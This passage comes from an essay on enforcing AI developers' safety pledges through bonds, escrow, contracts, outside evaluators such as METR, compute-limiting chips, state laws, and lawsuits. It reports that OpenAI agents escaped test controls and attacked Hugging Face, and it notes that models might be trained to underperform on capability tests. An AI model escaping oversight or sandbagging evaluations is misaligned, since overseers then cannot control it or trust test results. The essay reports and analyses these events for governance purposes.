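In the earlier example, a company would save $6 billion by avoiding a delay, and future trust was worth only $1.6 billion to it because it might soon stop needing a good reputation. If p is one-half, the bond must be at least

(6 − 1.6) / 0.5 = $8.8 billion.

| Chance that the company loses the bond after a breach | Smallest bond that works |
|---|---|
| 10% | $44 billion |
| 25% | $17.6 billion |
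| 50% | $8.8 billion |
| 90% | $4.9 billion |

Better inspection can therefore greatly reduce the size of the bond needed. The figures are also based on the assumption that the company loses the $1.6 billion of trust after any breach, even one that nobody finds. If people withdraw their trust only when someone finds the breach, and the chance of that is 50%, the expected loss is $0.8 billion and the bond must rise to $10.4 billion.

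Judges also make mistakes. Let e be the chance that the judge finds a breach when the company kept its word. The company then risks the bond whatever it does, and only the difference between the two risks deters it:

G ≤ V + (p − e)B.

If e is 5%, the bond has to be about $9.8 billion, and a company that keeps its promise still expects to lose about $490 million. Few companies would accept that for a pledge as vague as releasing only "safe" models.

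Tying up so much cash is expensive even if nobody ever claims it. If the company could earn 15% a year by investing $8.8 billion in its own business, and the bond money earns 4% in government debt, the company gives up almost $1 billion a year. A company that values its reputation at only $1.6 billion has little reason to pay that. Like other strong commitment devices, a bond is easiest to obtain early, before the developer knows it will want to break the pledge.

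Shares would be cheaper to put up than cash. At OpenAI's October 2025 value of about $500 billion, $8.8 billion was about 1.8% of the company. A trustee could hold shares of that value and transfer them to a charity only after a breach. Unlike a fixed sum, the bond would grow with the company. But existing shareholders would bear the loss, so the bond would deter managers only if they own many shares or fear the shareholders' reaction.

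No leading AI developer appears to have posted a bond of either kind for a safety pledge.

### Escrow and the rule against penalties

A cash bond is usually held in escrow, where a bank or lawyer keeps the money and pays it out under agreed instructions. Escrow agents do not want to decide technical disputes, so the instructions should tell the agent to pay when it receives the evaluator's signed finding. The charity should sign the escrow agreement too, because otherwise the other parties could usually change it without the charity's consent.

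Coal mining shows why an outside party should hold the money behind an AI developer's pledge. Before they can get a mining permit, American coal companies must provide a financial guarantee that they will restore the land. Some states let large companies rely on their own finances instead of providing outside security, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer's promise to pay could fail in the same way without outside security, especially if an accident ruined the developer.

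The $8.8 billion sum may itself be unenforceable, because it is based on the developer's gain and the charity that claims it may have lost nothing. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the parties may agree on damages in advance only if the amount is reasonable in light of the loss and how hard the loss is to prove. A larger sum is an unenforceable penalty, and a similar limit applies to bonds.

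English law is more flexible. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who stayed almost an hour too long in a free car park. The operator had suffered no direct loss, but it had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave on time. A safety charity could argue that it has a similar interest in careful AI development, though a claim for billions would be hard to justify on that basis.

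The developer could instead agree to pay a set price if it releases a model without a particular test, as in the escape clause that cost the company 4 units. Paying would then be one way to perform the contract, not a penalty for breaching it. Courts consider how a clause works rather than just what it is called, so the developer would need a real choice between running the test and paying.

### Rights for people who did not sign

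Two parties can give a third person the right to enforce their contract. American courts usually ask whether the parties intended to benefit that person, and are reluctant to find that they did when a company contracts with a government on the public's behalf.

In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), unemployed residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that had taken federal money to train and employ them but had not provided the jobs. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts, partly because the contracts already provided for refunds to the government and a government process for settling disputes. If an AI developer promised a government that it would test its models, the people exposed to the risks of AI probably could not enforce that promise either.

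A developer could avoid the problem by naming an enforcer. For example, its contract with an outside laboratory could give a particular charity the right to sue if the developer releases a model before the laboratory has finished testing it. The contract should also bar the two parties from removing this right without the charity's consent. Otherwise they may be able to cancel it before the charity has relied on it.

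Customers, investors and governments can also demand safety terms in their own contracts with developers, but they can waive those terms too. A customer that wants a model quickly may not insist on the final safety test, and the Pentagon used its bargaining power to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement with California is the clearest safety contract that a leading developer has signed with an outsider, but it doesn't specify how much OpenAI would owe for a breach.

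Investors already use contracts that make a company pay more if it breaks a public promise. The Italian power company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed an emissions target. It missed its 2023 target, and the rate rose without anyone having to prove that the miss had harmed them. But a quarter of a point on $10 billion of debt is only $25 million a year, which would hardly influence a developer facing a delay that would cost it $6 billion.

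Insurance works differently because it normally covers accidents. California law bars insurers from covering losses that a policyholder caused wilfully. An insurer can still demand tests and inspections before it sells a policy, and charge careless developers more. However, an insurer that covers only the first $500 million of damage has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

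### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few detailed attempts to draft an AI developer's public promise as a contract. The developer would agree now to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The proposal mainly concerns sharing the benefits of AI, but a safety pledge written as a contract would face many of the same difficulties.

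Under the clause, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe 1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion.

If the chance of such profits is one in a thousand, the expected cost at signing is only $209 million. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that goodwill from employees, governments and the public could make signing worthwhile. They also argue that American corporate law gives directors enough discretion to sign, as it does for charitable donations.

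The clause costs a company little at signing, but if the windfall arrives, the company can save $209 billion by escaping the contract, and it will already have received any goodwill it gained by signing years earlier. It might move profits to an affiliate that never signed, or spend the money on growth so that it never appears as profit. Accounting rules can limit these tactics, but it is less clear that a court could collect from a company with profits equal to 2% of world output. Such a company might have enough political influence to get the law changed.

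Another objection is that governments should tax such profits and decide democratically how to spend them. This argument is strong within the company's home country but weaker for people elsewhere, whose governments may be unable to tax the company.

Developers that sign might also find it harder to attract investors than rivals that don't. The thresholds reduce this problem, because most investors can become very rich before the developer owes much under the clause. For the same reason, the clause would do little to slow a race, since the winner in this example keeps almost 90% of its profits.

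Unlike most safety pledges, the clause depends on profits, which auditors already measure, so a judge would not have to decide whether a model was dangerous. No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns had a similar aim, as does the OpenAI Foundation's warrant.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Developers have gone further in adopting independent review. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

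Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires anyone who conducts a full external review of the company's risk reports to understand how tests of AI models can mislead. Reviewers must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. They also may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family tie, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone who works there. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

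Anthropic must send reviewers the private version of the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. It may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It then asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the public version leaves out anything important. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

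Outside reviewers have less influence because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, and any plans that depend on it, before the review begins. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, but it has not promised to.

The terms of independent reviews have varied. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's August risk report. They saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after it commented.

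On 15 October, Anthropic announced much wider access for METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators can work in Anthropic's offices with employee-like access, and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

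### What METR found, and what it could publish

METR published its largest review on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on tests, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

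METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

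Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic deleted most of the key evidence. METR had agreed to let the company remove any non-public information. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had deleted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

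That may be a fair compromise, since publishing the details could speed up the race that worries people. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR acknowledged that much of the deleted evidence was open to several interpretations.

METR's review of the August risk report shows more clearly what an outsider can add. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

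Only someone who had read both versions could have made that comparison. The difference mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling of progress. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

METR may have influenced Anthropic's announcement five days later that it had met the threshold, but METR could not have required the announcement. It also cannot order another test, delay a model or make Anthropic follow its advice.

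Critics doubt that METR is independent enough even to judge. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

METR's published criticism is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found serious problems with a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence, including its sample size and how it framed questions. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can change its own policy and reviewers who lose their access have no obvious way to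 get it back.

An evaluator may also be less independent if the developer pays it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic believes pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator with many other clients can afford to lose one, but it may also hope to sell that client other services.

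Evaluators can protect themselves to some extent by publishing their own reports. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and also works with Anthropic, does this alongside the company's report where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody can take its findings out of context.

A developer could combine review with a bond that depends on facts that are easy to prove. Because METR's plausible estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, no judge could fairly take billions of dollars from a company over whether its progress had doubled. It would be much easier to prove that the company ended an evaluator's access early, withheld a report or released a model before a named test was complete. Tying the bond to those facts would also help answer Gyges's complaint, because the company would lose money if it revoked access early.

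Public authorities can demand documents that METR may not publish, even when a reviewer stays silent about deleted evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Chips that enforce a promise

A developer could also use its chips to bind itself to a pledge. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. They focus mainly on agreements between countries, but a company could use the same device.

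The second processor would monitor the data and instructions that pass in and out of the AI chip. It could confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of computing power to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design. It could also enforce a rule by not running if the rule were broken. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might also destroy the chip.

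A pledge to pause for six months could work as follows:

1. The developer sets a limit of 10²⁶ calculations on any training run and gives the power to change the limit to an outside body.
2. The chips count the calculations in each run and share the totals with one another. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a run reaches the limit after about 29 days.
3. The chips then stop the run. After six months the rule expires, unless the developer has agreed to renew it.

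This would be a hard commitment device because the developer would have to defeat the hardware to break its promise, and could not reinterpret the rule when it became inconvenient. The outside body's power to change the limit would be useful in an emergency, but the company could also lobby that body to change it.

A limit on computing power that looks strict today may allow a dangerous model later, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could also require tests of a model's abilities during training. They acknowledge that developers might train a model to do badly on such tests, and that preventing this is a very difficult unsolved problem. A developer could also move its work to ordinary chips, unless inspectors knew about all its data centres.

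Some of the parts already exist. Chipmakers sell processors that can encrypt data while working on it and confirm which software they are running. But as of April 2025, when Petrie and colleagues wrote, this technology did not yet cover jobs spread across many of the leading AI chips, as large training runs are. The cases would also have to withstand attack by governments, and everyone relying on them would have to trust the factories that made them. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. No AI developer appears to have put its training under such a lock.

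## Laws that hold companies to their published safety policies

Since 2025, several legislatures have passed laws that require developers to publish a safety policy, whereas posting a bond or locking their chips is voluntary. Developers still write most of the policy themselves, but a public official can punish them for departing from it or making false statements about it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which setting rules early may entrench ineffective safety methods, but waiting leaves people exposed. Because of this dilemma, and because companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets companies choose their methods but requires them to disclose their evidence and gives officials the power to check it.

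### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The main duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they set danger thresholds, test for catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. They must also publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments.

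SB 53 makes a pledge in the framework binding, because the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks it. But the developer keeps most of the residual control. It chooses its own thresholds and can change them whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could weaken its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain itself the following month. (OpenAI's agreement with California requires notice before certain changes, not after.)

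Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed public disclosure of risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services now receives confidential summaries instead.

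Another change limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. According to the California State Assembly, developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law and a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, considers that a mistake.

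California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 yet. The closest thing to a test is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February without safeguards that critics thought its policy required. Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both SB 53 and its own policy. OpenAI replied that the policy was ambiguous. That would also be its natural defence in court, so a law that holds companies to their own policies gives them a reason to keep the wording vague.

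### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. They also cut the largest penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

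New York's law goes further than California's in its rulemaking power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, so the state can respond to new risks without passing another statute. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

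The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, whatever they have promised. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that sign must write a safety framework, follow it and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.

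| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same group | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk |
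| Changing the policy | Allowed; publish changes and reasons within 30 days | Much the same | Allowed; record the reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
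| Public enforcement by early December 2026 | Apparently none | None; enforcement starts in January 2027 | Apparently no fines; the power to fine began in August 2026 |

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Neither state's attorney general has a comparable power under the new laws, although a court might issue such an order under older laws.

### Federal attempts to override the states

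On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so either the agencies have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress has to pass a new statute that overrides it.

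In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a plan in Congress to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out. A year later it had not passed a law that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and Trump had instead given developers a self-regulatory safety framework. Developers that dislike the state laws therefore still have to obey them, but have some reason to hope that the laws will not last.

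### One million dollars against six billion

California's largest penalty for one violation is $1 million, about one six-thousandth of the $6 billion that the company in the earlier example saved by skipping a delay. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes.

If the state has an even chance of proving the breach, the penalty alone would have to exceed $12 billion to deter the company. That is 12,000 violations at California's maximum of $1 million each. SB 53 does not say how to count violations, but no sensible method is likely to give 12,000 for one early release. The EU's limit is much closer to the amount needed. Three per cent of the company's $50 billion revenue is $1.5 billion, a quarter of the $6 billion gain. The EU penalty would match the gain if the company's revenue were $200 billion and a fine were certain.

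The state laws can still matter by making breaches easier to discover. The company in the example stood to lose $9.5 billion of future trust, but an even chance of discovery was too low to stop it. Suppose that published reports and SB 53's protection for whistleblowers raise the chance to 70%. The expected loss becomes

0.7 × $9.5 billion = $6.65 billion,

which is enough. The fine adds only $700,000. This works only for a company that still values its reputation, and only if the public cares about the breach once it hears of it.

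### When a broken promise is deception

Older laws against misleading the public also apply to AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

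The agency has used this power mainly in privacy cases. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking public promises about users' data, and Facebook agreed to an order that governed its later conduct. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for breaking an order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking its order. An AI developer might likewise avoid a fine for first breaking a safety pledge, but face a serious penalty if it then broke the resulting order.

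A company cannot always protect itself by rewriting its promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had told customers that it would not share their information without consent. It then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected. In 2004, the FTC treated this as unlawful because customers had provided the data under the old terms. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a developer that weakens its safety policy usually changes how it will treat future models, and most customers cannot point to anything they gave up under the old policy.

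Materiality is the harder problem, because a promise to pause at a danger threshold may not influence anyone's choice of chatbot, whereas people plainly care who sees their data. The FTC would find it easier to challenge a claim about the product itself, such as a statement that a model has passed a particular test. The agency is already interested in the industry. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports in autumn 2026 that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

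State consumer laws reach further. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected these statements as part of a public debate. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the state could punish Nike if the statements were misleading, because Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations to likely customers. The two sides settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the claims were misleading.

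Under this ruling, a developer's factual statements about how it tests and guards its models can probably be challenged in court, even if they appear in a policy document rather than an advertisement. An essay urging Congress to regulate AI would have much stronger protection.

Kasky could sue without having lost anything himself, but California voters changed the law in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property. The attorney general can sue without such a loss and can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can be far larger than under SB 53. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

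### The state suits against OpenAI

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI tests whether deception law can enforce safety pledges. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight when it was not following its own internal policies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from such tests. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53.

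*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky conduct. An order about how OpenAI runs its tests would benefit the public more than a fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. This reply may persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

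California will need documents to prove what OpenAI did internally. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even an enforcer with subpoena power can struggle to learn whether a company kept its word.

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and wants to hold Altman personally liable. According to Fortune, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers. The suit includes ten claims, among them fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). At the maximum penalty, 600,000 violations would cost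 OpenAI the $6 billion in the example. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT, alleging that it harms children and gives adults dangerous advice.

These suits mostly concern what a product did to the people using it, so they fit consumer law well. They offer less guidance on promises about catastrophic risk, because the people in danger may never have been customers. No court appears to have decided any of the suits on the merits.

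In November, four advocacy groups filed a private suit asking a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Much of their evidence for the danger comes from the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The groups must first show that they lost money or property. They may be able to, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff or funds to respond to the conduct. But executives have a reason to give fewer candid warnings if those warnings can be used as evidence against them.

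### Safety statements and investors

A developer that sells shares must also avoid misleading investors. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, investors who sue must prove that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. The rule covers shares sold privately as well as shares in listed companies. If a prospectus like Anthropic's contains a material falsehood, however, people who bought the shares it offered can usually recover their losses from the company without proving intent.

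Courts rarely treat general statements of principle as fraud. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), investors sued after Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code. The company had publicised the code after an earlier scandal, and the investors argued that this implied its leaders were following it. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because it considered the code inherently aspirational, meaning that it described how people should behave without guaranteeing that they did.

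"Safety is at the core of our mission" would almost certainly get the same treatment. "An outside laboratory tested this model before release" would not, because it is either true or false. A promise such as "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it" can mislead investors if the company had already decided to skip the test when it made the promise, but a sincere promise does not become fraud merely because the company later changes its mind.

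The court also noted that regulators effectively require listed companies to publish an ethics code, so investors learn little when a company publishes one. A developer could make the same argument about a framework that SB 53 requires, but the argument is weaker there because the law also requires the developer to follow the framework, and investors can reasonably expect a company to obey the law.

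Specific safety claims have led to large settlements. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and cited a low accident rate. In 2010, an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Investors sued, alleging that the accident figures were false, and the company settled for $265 million after a court let the case proceed. Investors can also sue over misleading warnings. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing security failures as a possible risk without disclosing one it had already found. An AI developer would be exposed to the same claim if it told investors that its models "could" escape from a test when it knew that some already had.

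But securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. If a company secretly skips a safety test, earns $6 billion and causes no accident, its shareholders have lost nothing. They can sue only after the truth comes out and the share price falls. A company may also avoid liability under Rule 10b-5 by staying silent, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the rule's ban on misleading statements does not cover pure omissions.

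### Do companies respond by promising less?

If a law punishes companies for breaking their own policies, a cautious lawyer will advise them to write policies they cannot break. Nike's response to the *Kasky* ruling shows this worry is realistic. It withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public and did not publish another until 2005, after the case settled.

SB 53 prevents outright silence, because a large developer must publish a framework. It does much less to prevent a weak one. Suppose a strict policy prevents 10 units of harm when a company keeps it, and companies keep it 70% of the time without enforcement, for an average of 7. A weak policy prevents 4 and companies always keep it. Now suppose that enforcement makes companies keep whatever they publish, but that a share w of them switch to the weak policy. The average becomes

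10(1 − w) + 4w,

which is better than 7 only if fewer than half of them switch.

Anthropic's documents offer some evidence of how a company responds to SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is explicitly voluntary and does not adopt the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Where the law's requirements differ from the policy, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents, including a compliance framework it published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The attorney general would therefore find it easier to enforce the compliance framework than the more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy.

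This supports part of the objection, since the separation limits what the state can easily enforce. But it may also have let Anthropic keep publishing goals it would not have risked putting in a legal document. The separation also does not let Anthropic mislead people about the voluntary policy, because SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, and consumer law also applies.

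Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused this, because the company already had a separate compliance framework, gave competition as its reason, and had begun loosening the policy before the law existed.

The best reply to the objection is that a law can set a minimum. In the example, if every policy had to prevent at least 6 units of harm, enforcement would be worthwhile unless more than three-quarters of companies fell back to the minimum. SB 53 sets almost no minimum, because it lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't specify how good the answers must be. The legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal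 Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set minimum safety measures and hold companies to them.

California may now move in that direction. In November 2026, a state report recommended that the government, not the companies, set baseline standards for all developers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the report also calls for independent testing throughout a model's development, power to order an emergency shutdown, and authority to limit AI systems' work on improving themselves. The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law.

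A minimum can go out of date, as Anthropic's testing rules did, so someone needs the power to revise it quickly. New York's new office could make some of these revisions through its rules. A common minimum also addresses Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause, that careful companies would stop while careless ones carried on. Anthropic suggests in its policy that outside bodies should judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. California can impose that on companies within its jurisdiction, but a developer that neither operates nor sells there could carry on without it.
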